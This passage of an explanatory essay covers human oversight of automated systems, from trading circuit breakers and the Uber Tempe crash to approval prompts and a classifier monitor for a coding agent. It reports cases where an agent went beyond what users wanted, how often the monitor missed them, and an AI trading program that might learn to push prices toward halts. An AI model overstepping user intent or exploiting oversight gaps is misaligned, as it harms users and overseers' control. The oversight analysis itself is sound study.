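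Some of the buyers were missing because many trading firms had human circuit-breakers, which stopped their systems when prices moved too far so that staff could assess the situation before resuming. This was prudent for each firm, but when many firms stopped at once, they removed the orders that would have kept prices sensible. A market-wide halt might have helped, but at the time it required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, and the Dow fell by a little over 9%.

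### How Knight Capital's software went wrong

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It used a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Knight had rewritten part of the router to join a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

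The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 and never deleted. Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. Power Peg could still run, but it would no longer stop when an order was complete.

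The new code reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe as long as the new code replaced the old on all eight of the router's servers. Knight installed it in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth used the marker's old meaning and started Power Peg, which sent out small orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders resulted in 4 million trades, an average of nearly 19,000 each.

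Divided evenly over the 45 minutes, the loss comes to

$460 million ÷ 45 ≈ $10.2 million a minute,

or about $170,000 a second. This is only an average, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares. The size of the unwanted positions is a better measure of how little time the staff had. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without having them. Together these positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute.

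### Ninety-seven emails

The first warning came before any harm. From about 8:01 a.m., some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused a Knight system to send automatic emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails by 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived.

Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half to act, and a technician who understood the message could have corrected the eighth server before the firm lost any money. The SEC thought that including these emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event. That is probably right, although the wording of the error would have puzzled many readers. A message that a function is disabled does not sound urgent, especially when the function has been out of use for nine years.

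Once the market opened, Knight had much less time to react. The unwanted shares began collecting in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate, the positions would have passed that limit in less than a second, but the limit was not connected to the router. Knight relied on people watching a monitoring tool called PMON, which had no automatic alarms and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them already.

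Senior staff noticed a large position building up at the opening, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account held shares from several sources. PMON also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its reports became inaccurate. The flood of trades therefore both produced the losses and degraded the tool that people were using to understand them.

### The fix that spread the fault

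Knight had no written procedures for such an emergency and left its technology staff to find the problem while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New orders then activated the old Power Peg code still on those servers, so all eight were now faulty.

Knight's engineers returned to the previous version of the software because the trouble had begun on the new version's first morning, and this is a standard remedy. But they had misdiagnosed the fault, and the system was still running while they tried to repair it. Disconnecting the router would have required no diagnosis. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without it, an engineer had to decide whether to cut off customers' orders before anyone had identified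 the fault.

An automatic halt could have prevented most of the loss even with a loose limit. If the router had stopped once its unexplained positions reached $200 million, a hundred times the account's limit, it would have halted after about 80 seconds at the average rate. The loss would have been about $14 million (460 × 200 ÷ 6,650) if it grew in proportion to the positions. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. A false alarm would have interrupted customers' orders, but that disruption seems small compared with the risk.

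When Knight finally stopped the router, it was still left with the trades already made, just as the crew of Ethiopian 302 still had a stabilizer out of position after cutting power to the trim motor. The trades also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the 45 minutes and the price moved by over 10%, so some paid too much and others got a bargain.

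An SEC rule that might have prevented the loss had been in force since 2011. It required firms like Knight to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond a firm's financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself failed. In October 2011, Knight had mistakenly traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, but it then changed only the system involved. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the rule.

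### When halts caused more halts

The price bands also had problems on the morning of 24 August 2015, after fears about China's economy had driven markets down worldwide. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the E-mini fell by 5% before the US stock market opened, the most its rules allowed. After the opening, the bands repeatedly paused trading in individual securities.

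Most of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a basket of investments and trade like a single share. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 pauses, all in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* that ETFs accounted for about 85% of the pauses. If the 85% estimate is right, each of the 327 products paused about three times on average. SEC economists found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs, or about one in five, moved far enough to trigger a pause.

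An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because trading firms buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. They can only do this if they know what the basket is worth. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes ETF prices falling while the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards were still delaying the start of trading in nearly half of the securities the funds held. Firms that could not value a basket had good reason not to buy the fund, so its price fell until the bands paused trading in it too. This can't be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, and the stocks it holds trade on a different exchange.

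The rules for reopening prolonged the disruption. For some securities, the exchange NYSE Arca limited the reopening price to within 1% of the last trade before the pause. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $40 a share, but the fund paused after a panicked sale at $30. It can reopen at no more than $30.30. With a 10% band, it can then rise to about $33.30 before pausing again, and to about $37 before the pause after that. The fund needs two more five-minute pauses to return to its proper price, although nothing is wrong with it any more. The fund industry's association, ICI, noted that some pauses came within a minute of a security opening or reopening.

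These pauses were false alarms because they interrupted prices that were returning to normal. ICI reported that the heads of two exchange companies blamed the trading rules. That explanation suited the fund industry, but it also meant the exchanges were criticising a system they had helped to build. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) said the bands had worked as intended against contagion, but that inconsistencies between exchanges had made matters worse. The exchanges later agreed to coordinate how they reopen halted securities.

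### China's four-day rule

On 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer, China introduced market-wide halts based on the CSI 300 index. A move of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% closed the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times of the halts that followed:

| Date | 5% halt | 7% halt | Trading between the halts |
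|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | 1:12 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. | under 7 minutes |
| 7 January | 9:42 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. | about 1 minute |

On 7 January, the market was open for about 13 minutes in all. According to BOFIT (2016), a research unit of Finland's central bank, the regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, and said it had increased volatility instead of reducing it.

Critics blamed a rush to sell as prices neared the limit, which researchers call the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. In his model, people who have to trade, for example because they need cash, normally spread their orders over time to get better prices. If a halt seems close, they trade sooner to avoid being stuck with their positions. Their selling moves the price towards the limit and makes the halt more likely.

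If an investor sees a probability q that the market will close before she can sell, and being locked in would cost her a share c of her holding, she should be willing to sell now at a discount of up to q × c. With q at 30% and c at 5%, she would accept a price 1.5% lower. If other people's selling raises q to 60%, she would accept a price 3% lower, a larger drop than the two percentage points between China's limits. Once the first halt ended, it may not have taken many such investors to trigger the second.

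A halt in one share gives people less reason to hurry than a market-wide halt, because they can still sell their other shares. The Conversation's *China's stock market is in for a turbulent 2016* objected to the market-wide rule on these grounds shortly after it took effect. In Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016), a broker describes investors rushing to sell after the first halt, and trading volume reached its highest of the day.

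### Did the limit cause the rush?

Investors might have sold just as fast after a 5% fall with no limit ahead, so heavy selling at that point does not prove the theory. Jian and colleagues tested it by examining how Chinese index futures prices moved as the index fell towards a limit. They used second-by-second prices from the four days the rule was in force and the ten trading days before it.

As prices approached the limit, sudden jumps too large to be normal fluctuation became more likely. Demand for immediate trades also rose, but the orders available to meet it did not increase. Ordinary volatility did not rise, and neither did the chance that the next price movement would be downward. Both results count against the simplest version of the theory. In a comparison period with a similarly large fall but no halts in force, the distance to where the limit would have been had no significant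 effect on jumps.

The comparison makes this better evidence than the brokers' stories, but it still rests on two days when the market reached the limits. Jian and colleagues also assume that no major economic news arrived during those four days, which is doubtful. A weak manufacturing survey appeared on 4 January, and on the 7th China's central bank set the yuan lower by an unusually large amount. Some of the jumps may have been reactions to this news. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and added to volatility, but they studied the same two days.

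Studies of the magnet effect in other markets have mixed results. Jian and colleagues cite three that found no effect and a larger number that did, but most concern price limits on single shares, because market-wide halts are so rare. The US market had four more in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic pushed the S&P 500 down past its 7% limit on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The index did not reach the next limit, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later judged that the halts had calmed the market, though its members were partly assessing their own rules.

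The first two US limits are six percentage points apart, while China's were only two points apart, so American investors had less reason to fear an immediate second halt. This seems the most likely explanation for the different outcomes, though the markets also differ in other ways, including the large share of trading by individuals in China. On the morning of 8 April 2025, as markets fell over new US tariffs, Indonesia's exchange raised its first limit from 5% to 8%, and the index fell past the new limit at the opening. Raising a limit avoids some unnecessary halts, but doing so on the day of a crash also signals to investors that the exchange expects trouble.

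The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI trading programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Exchanges publish the price moves that trigger a halt, so a program that learns from past trading could also learn to sell just before a halt, as people may have done in China, or to push prices towards one.

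## Automated cars that ask a driver to take over

A stock exchange reaches its safe state as soon as it stops accepting trades, but a car on a motorway needs several seconds and a clear stretch of road to stop. Until then, somebody or something has to steer. SAE International, a standards body, grades automated cars by how much of this work they leave to a person:

| SAE level | What the person in the car may do | Who has to notice a problem |
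|---|---|---|
| 2, such as Tesla's Autopilot | Must supervise the driving constantly | The driver |
| 3, such as Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot | May look away, but must take over on request | The car |
| 4, such as Waymo's robotaxis | May sleep, because the car needs no driver within its service area | The car, with remote staff to advise it |

Test cars may not fit neatly into these levels. In 2018 Uber was developing software to drive set routes without help, but the company relied on a test operator behind the wheel to prevent crashes. The operator therefore had to supervise the car constantly, like the driver of a Level 2 car.

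### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records and a camera facing the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
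|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 44 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
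| 1.5 | 44 | She becomes an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second |
| about 1 | 43 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 41 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

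The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It therefore kept treating her as something that had just appeared, even though she was steadily crossing the road. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely met people doing so, and Uber's training prepared operators for it.

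### One second without braking

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or for braking force to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it withheld the brakes for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator had a chance to take over during that second, but no alarm sounded when it began.

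Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. If the danger remained after the delay, the car braked only if it could avoid the collision within the same two limits. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently. The software therefore reduced the car's speed least when it could no longer prevent a crash.

The limits probably mattered as much as the delay. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted force (7 ÷ 5), and the car had 1.2 seconds left. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked at once within these limits, the impact would still have been at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later allowed the force to build up four times as fast, which would have cut the impact speed to 20 to 25 mph. The software would have had to recognise the danger earlier to prevent the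 crash.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

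Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The system could respond to pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed when the system would have braked. But Thatcham Research, a British research organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy and a standard Volvo, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The factory system would probably have at least made the crash less severe.

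### The operator Uber relied on

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

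The driver had reacted well to an earlier alarm. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The same response to an alarm 5.6 seconds before impact would have left her barely enough time to stop. An alarm for every object the software could not classify would have sounded far too often, but the one she got came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to stop.

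The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's weak supervision among the contributing factors. It also noted that people get worse at monitoring automation as its failures become rarer. She had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Her phone use was a serious breach of the rules, but a company that puts hundreds of people in this job should expect some of them to stop paying attention.

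Uber had evidence that this was happening. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely reviewed its camera recordings, and usually only after someone reported a problem. In autumn 2017 it cut each car's crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The second person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and could have noticed a hazard or a colleague watching television.

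After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that sounded a chime when the person driving looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's safety systems on, removed the one-second delay and tested at no more than 25 mph. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but that is weak evidence of how the software would behave at 45 mph. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

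### How long drivers take

Handing control to the driver is harder in a Level 3 car than in Uber's car, because the driver may legitimately be reading when the car prompts them to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-urgent prompts, such as those given when a car is about to leave the motorway. Their 26 drivers either monitored the automation or read a newspaper, and took control when prompted. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) adds that the drivers were aged 20 to 52 and the simulated speed was 70 mph.

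The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which reports a long tail of slow responses. Drivers with a newspaper were slower, and their times varied more. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concluded that designers should consider the whole range of times, not just the average.

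Most other research reports averages. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average times, one for each group of drivers in each set of conditions. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72. At 70 mph a car covers 31.3 metres a second, so the differences in distance are large:

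| Takeover | Time (seconds) | Distance at 70 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest driver in Eriksson and Stanton | 1.9 | 59 |
| Overall average in Zhang and colleagues | 2.72 | 85 |
| Slowest group average in Zhang and colleagues | 19.79 | 619 |
| Slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton | 25.7 | 804 |

These distances show how far ahead a car must identify a problem if it relies on the driver to deal with it. The long-range radar on Uber's Volvo could detect objects up to 180 metres away, a distance a car at 70 mph covers in 5.8 seconds. That is enough for the average takeover, but the slowest driver would need more than four times as long. A car can warn the driver of a motorway exit well in advance because the exit is on the map, but the map won't show a tyre that has just fallen off a lorry.

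The slowest group, which averaged 19.79 seconds, had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry, so its times don't show how drivers would behave in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take longer to respond when they have more time, and distinguished drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do it quickly. Drivers with time to spare may sensibly check their mirrors and adjust their seats first.

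How quickly drivers responded depended partly on what they were doing and how the car warned them. In comparisons within studies, holding a phone or another device added an average of 1.33 seconds. Drivers responded about one second faster on their second takeover. They responded 1.41 seconds faster when the request included a sound than when it was purely visual, though few studies tested this. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age.

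The averages also leave out the worst results, because researchers had no takeover time to record for drivers who never responded before the simulated collision. Small studies also reveal little about rare cases. If all 26 drivers in an experiment take over within ten seconds, as many as 11% of all drivers could still be slower (0.89²⁶ ≈ 0.05). A manufacturer that sells 100,000 cars needs to know about much rarer failures.

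Nearly all this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a later review, notes that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

### Touching the wheel and driving well

Researchers commonly measure takeover time up to the moment the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver can do either before understanding what is wrong. In several experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. The pilot of flight 447 reacted in much the same way.

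A better measure of the takeover would include what the car does afterwards, such as how close it comes to an obstacle and how sharply it swerves. According to one review that Zhang and colleagues discuss, drivers given longer warnings took over more slowly but drove better, and less than 7 seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver. According to another, 10 seconds was adequate. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a figure, because their data are averages and crashes depend on the slowest drivers.

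Drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without being asked, after noticing something themselves. There is then no request from which to time the response, so *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* measures the time from the driver's first action to the automation disengaging. Researchers can use this measure in ordinary driving, but it cannot show when an attentive driver should have noticed the problem.

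### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, sets rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, but since January 2023 it has allowed speeds up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes. Countries choose whether to apply it, and the United States does not take part in this approval system.

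When the car approaches a limit of its abilities, it must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. It keeps driving while it waits. Within four seconds, the warning must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, braking at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. After a severe fault, it may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

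At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, the car covers 361 metres in the ten seconds. It then needs another 163 metres (36.1² ÷ 8) and nine seconds to stop. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken over more than six seconds after the car had stopped. Regulation 157 handles slow drivers much better than a system that switches itself off, because the car stops even if nobody responds.

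The whole sequence takes about 19 seconds, which is too long for a sudden obstacle. The regulation requires the car to handle such hazards itself, with full emergency braking if necessary. This requirement follows Bainbridge's advice for the fastest failures.

The car also has to check that the driver is available. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the controls. If it cannot confirm at least two of these within 30 seconds, it issues a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. A driver who falls asleep might therefore travel for 55 seconds (30 + 15 + 10), or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car starts to stop. This delay is acceptable only if the car can drive safely throughout.

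Stopping in a motorway lane is risky because other drivers may not expect a stationary car. A badly judged attempt to leave the lane can be worse. In October 2023 in San Francisco, another vehicle knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Because its software had misjudged the collision, the car then tried to pull over to reach a safe state, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath and injuring her further.

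Few cars have systems approved under the regulation. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval in December 2021, but the press reported in January 2026 that it was leaving Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class, partly because of weak demand. Regulators have meanwhile turned to other kinds of automation. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor drivers and warn them when they stop paying attention. In January 2026, a UN working party approved the draft of a broader regulation that also covers driverless vehicles.

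Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an approved system is driving. After a takeover request, this immunity lasts for a set transition period, and then the person becomes responsible for the driving. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in 2027. The Act's fairness will depend on whether the transition period is long enough for drivers who are slow to respond as well as typical ones.

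### Monitoring the driver in a Tesla

Tesla tells drivers who use Autopilot to supervise it constantly. For years it checked that they were doing so mainly with a sensor that detected small forces on the steering wheel. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in May 2016, the NTSB found that this method did not effectively ensure that drivers paid attention. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds.

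The NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. Most replied with their plans. In February 2020 the board's chairman said that Tesla was the only one that had not formally answered. Tesla began using a camera inside the car to monitor drivers in 2021.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which unlike the NTSB can order recalls, spent more than two years investigating Autopilot. In April 2024 it reported that Autopilot combined weak monitoring of drivers with permission to use the system in many conditions, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. An attentive driver can brake within five seconds, so inattention was probably a bigger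 factor in these crashes than lack of time.

Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with more prominent and frequent warnings. It agreed to the recall without accepting NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA closed the investigation four months later and opened another into whether the update had worked, because it was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the update.

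Juries have reached different conclusions about Tesla's responsibility for crashes. Two California juries found in Tesla's favour in 2023. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend. The driver was using Autopilot and reaching for a phone he had dropped. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment.

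Tesla replied that the driver was solely at fault. He had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed, and Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's account of that night is persuasive, and the jury did hold the driver responsible for two thirds of the harm. The verdict is consistent with the view that a careless driver and a system that allows carelessness can both contribute to a crash.

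### Remote help for robotaxis

A Level 4 robotaxi has no driver to take over, but it can contact a person in an office. Waymo, the largest US operator, says its remote staff answer questions, such as whether a lane is closed, and suggest routes while the car's software stays in control. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

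Remote staff therefore cannot replace a driver who can brake. If a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph, the car covers that distance in about 1.5 seconds. Even with an instant connection, a remote worker who needs the average 2.72 seconds to respond would be too late. Remote help works when the car can stop by itself and wait for an answer.

Remote workers can also give the wrong answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and sent a remote worker a query about whether the bus's warning signals were on. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the worker answered no, although the signals were on, and the car drove past the bus. Waiting for an answer had removed the time pressure, but the software then acted on the worker's mistake.

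The greater limit is that many cars may need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power failure knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars passed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. So many requests arrived together that cars waited at junctions for answers, blocking traffic, and Waymo suspended its service.

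One worker for 43 cars is plenty if the cars need help at unrelated times. But if 500 cars request help at the same moment, and 70 workers take 30 seconds to answer each request, the last car waits about three and a half minutes (500 ÷ 70 × 30 ≈ 214 seconds). Meanwhile, other cars reach junctions without working traffic lights and join the queue. The power failure was a common cause of the cars' need for help and the delay in providing it. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about outages so that they would request help less often, which shortens the queue but leaves more decisions to the software.

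## AI agents: approvals, stop commands and the EU rule on human oversight

An AI agent can stop and wait for a person's answer, much as a Waymo car can wait for a remote worker when its software is unsure what to do. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account or a program that runs commands. A person sets a goal, and the model chooses an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next one. This continues until the model treats the task as finished or something stops it.

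People have three main brakes on an agent:

- With approval before an action, the software shows the user what the agent proposes to do and waits. Nothing happens while the user is away.
- With a stop command, the agent works without asking and the user can interrupt it at any moment. It keeps going if the user notices nothing.
- With a halt triggered by monitoring, other software checks the agent's actions, and sometimes the reasoning the model writes out as it works. It then stops the agent or alerts someone who can.

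Stopping an agent is usually fairly safe, because files don't change by themselves. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and nobody can recall an email the agent has already sent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions, or about 8,000, as apparently irreversible.

### Approving and interrupting

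Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also studied whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed the settings. Experience changed how people used both approvals and interruptions:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
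| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise Claude but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

This is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are preventing harm. In 32% of cases, the most common reason, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include stopping a dangerous action as a separate category. People who reach 750 sessions are also likely to be those the agent has served well, so some of the difference may arise because less satisfied users leave, not because users learn from experience.

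A stop command also depends on somebody watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch throughout. By early January 2026, however, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, beyond the half-hour limit on vigilance that Bainbridge cited.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. This helps when the model is uncertain, but not when it confidently misreads an instruction and so doesn't ask.

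### Fatigue or justified trust

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and attributed it to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether users read the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9% of them, and a user who approved everything without reading would approve 100%. To tell the two apart, someone has to plant a dangerous command and see who rejects it.

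Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

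The decline fits the fatigue explanation, but fatigue cannot be the main problem, since testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Developers with their own files at risk might be more careful. Anthropic was also promoting an automatic alternative to manual approval, and its account does not say how many harmless prompts the testers rejected. Even so, real users could do much better than the testers' 13.6% catch rate and still miss most dangerous commands.

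*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The rise was larger between the earliest and latest tenths of reviews, from 27.9% to 42.4%, but people who did many reviews may be over-represented in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

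The approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think reflexive approval fits the data best, because approvals rose most among the reviewers whose comments fell most. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the companies updated their agents during the study. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the code's quality, so they could not rule out that the reviewers' trust was justified.

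Anthropic has some evidence that its own staff's trust in Claude Code is justified. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users in general reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they are evidently willing to say no. They see a plan once, when they have to think about the task anyway, whereas a prompt to approve a single command interrupts them while they are doing something else.

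Both explanations can be true. An agent can deserve trust on nearly every action, and the person approving its actions can still miss almost all of the exceptions.

Many users have removed this check. By June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had told Claude Code to run any command without asking, and another 43% had rules that had nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off.

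### Replacing the approver with software

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends risky actions to a separate model that blocks or allows them. A fast filter checks each action first and leans towards blocking. A slower check then rechecks whatever the filter flagged. When Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%.

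The full system also let more dangerous actions through than the filter alone. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The filter alone missed 6.6% of them, and the full system missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission.

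A false alarm causes little disruption in this design. Claude receives the refusal and usually finds a safer method, and the user hears about it only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. With few interruptions, users should find it easier to take each one seriously.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. Those included 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers rejected only six that auto mode allowed. Using both auto mode and a human approver would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

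The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 (116 × 0.136). Those commands seem to have been harder for people too, so multiplying the two miss rates would have overestimated the combined protection.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

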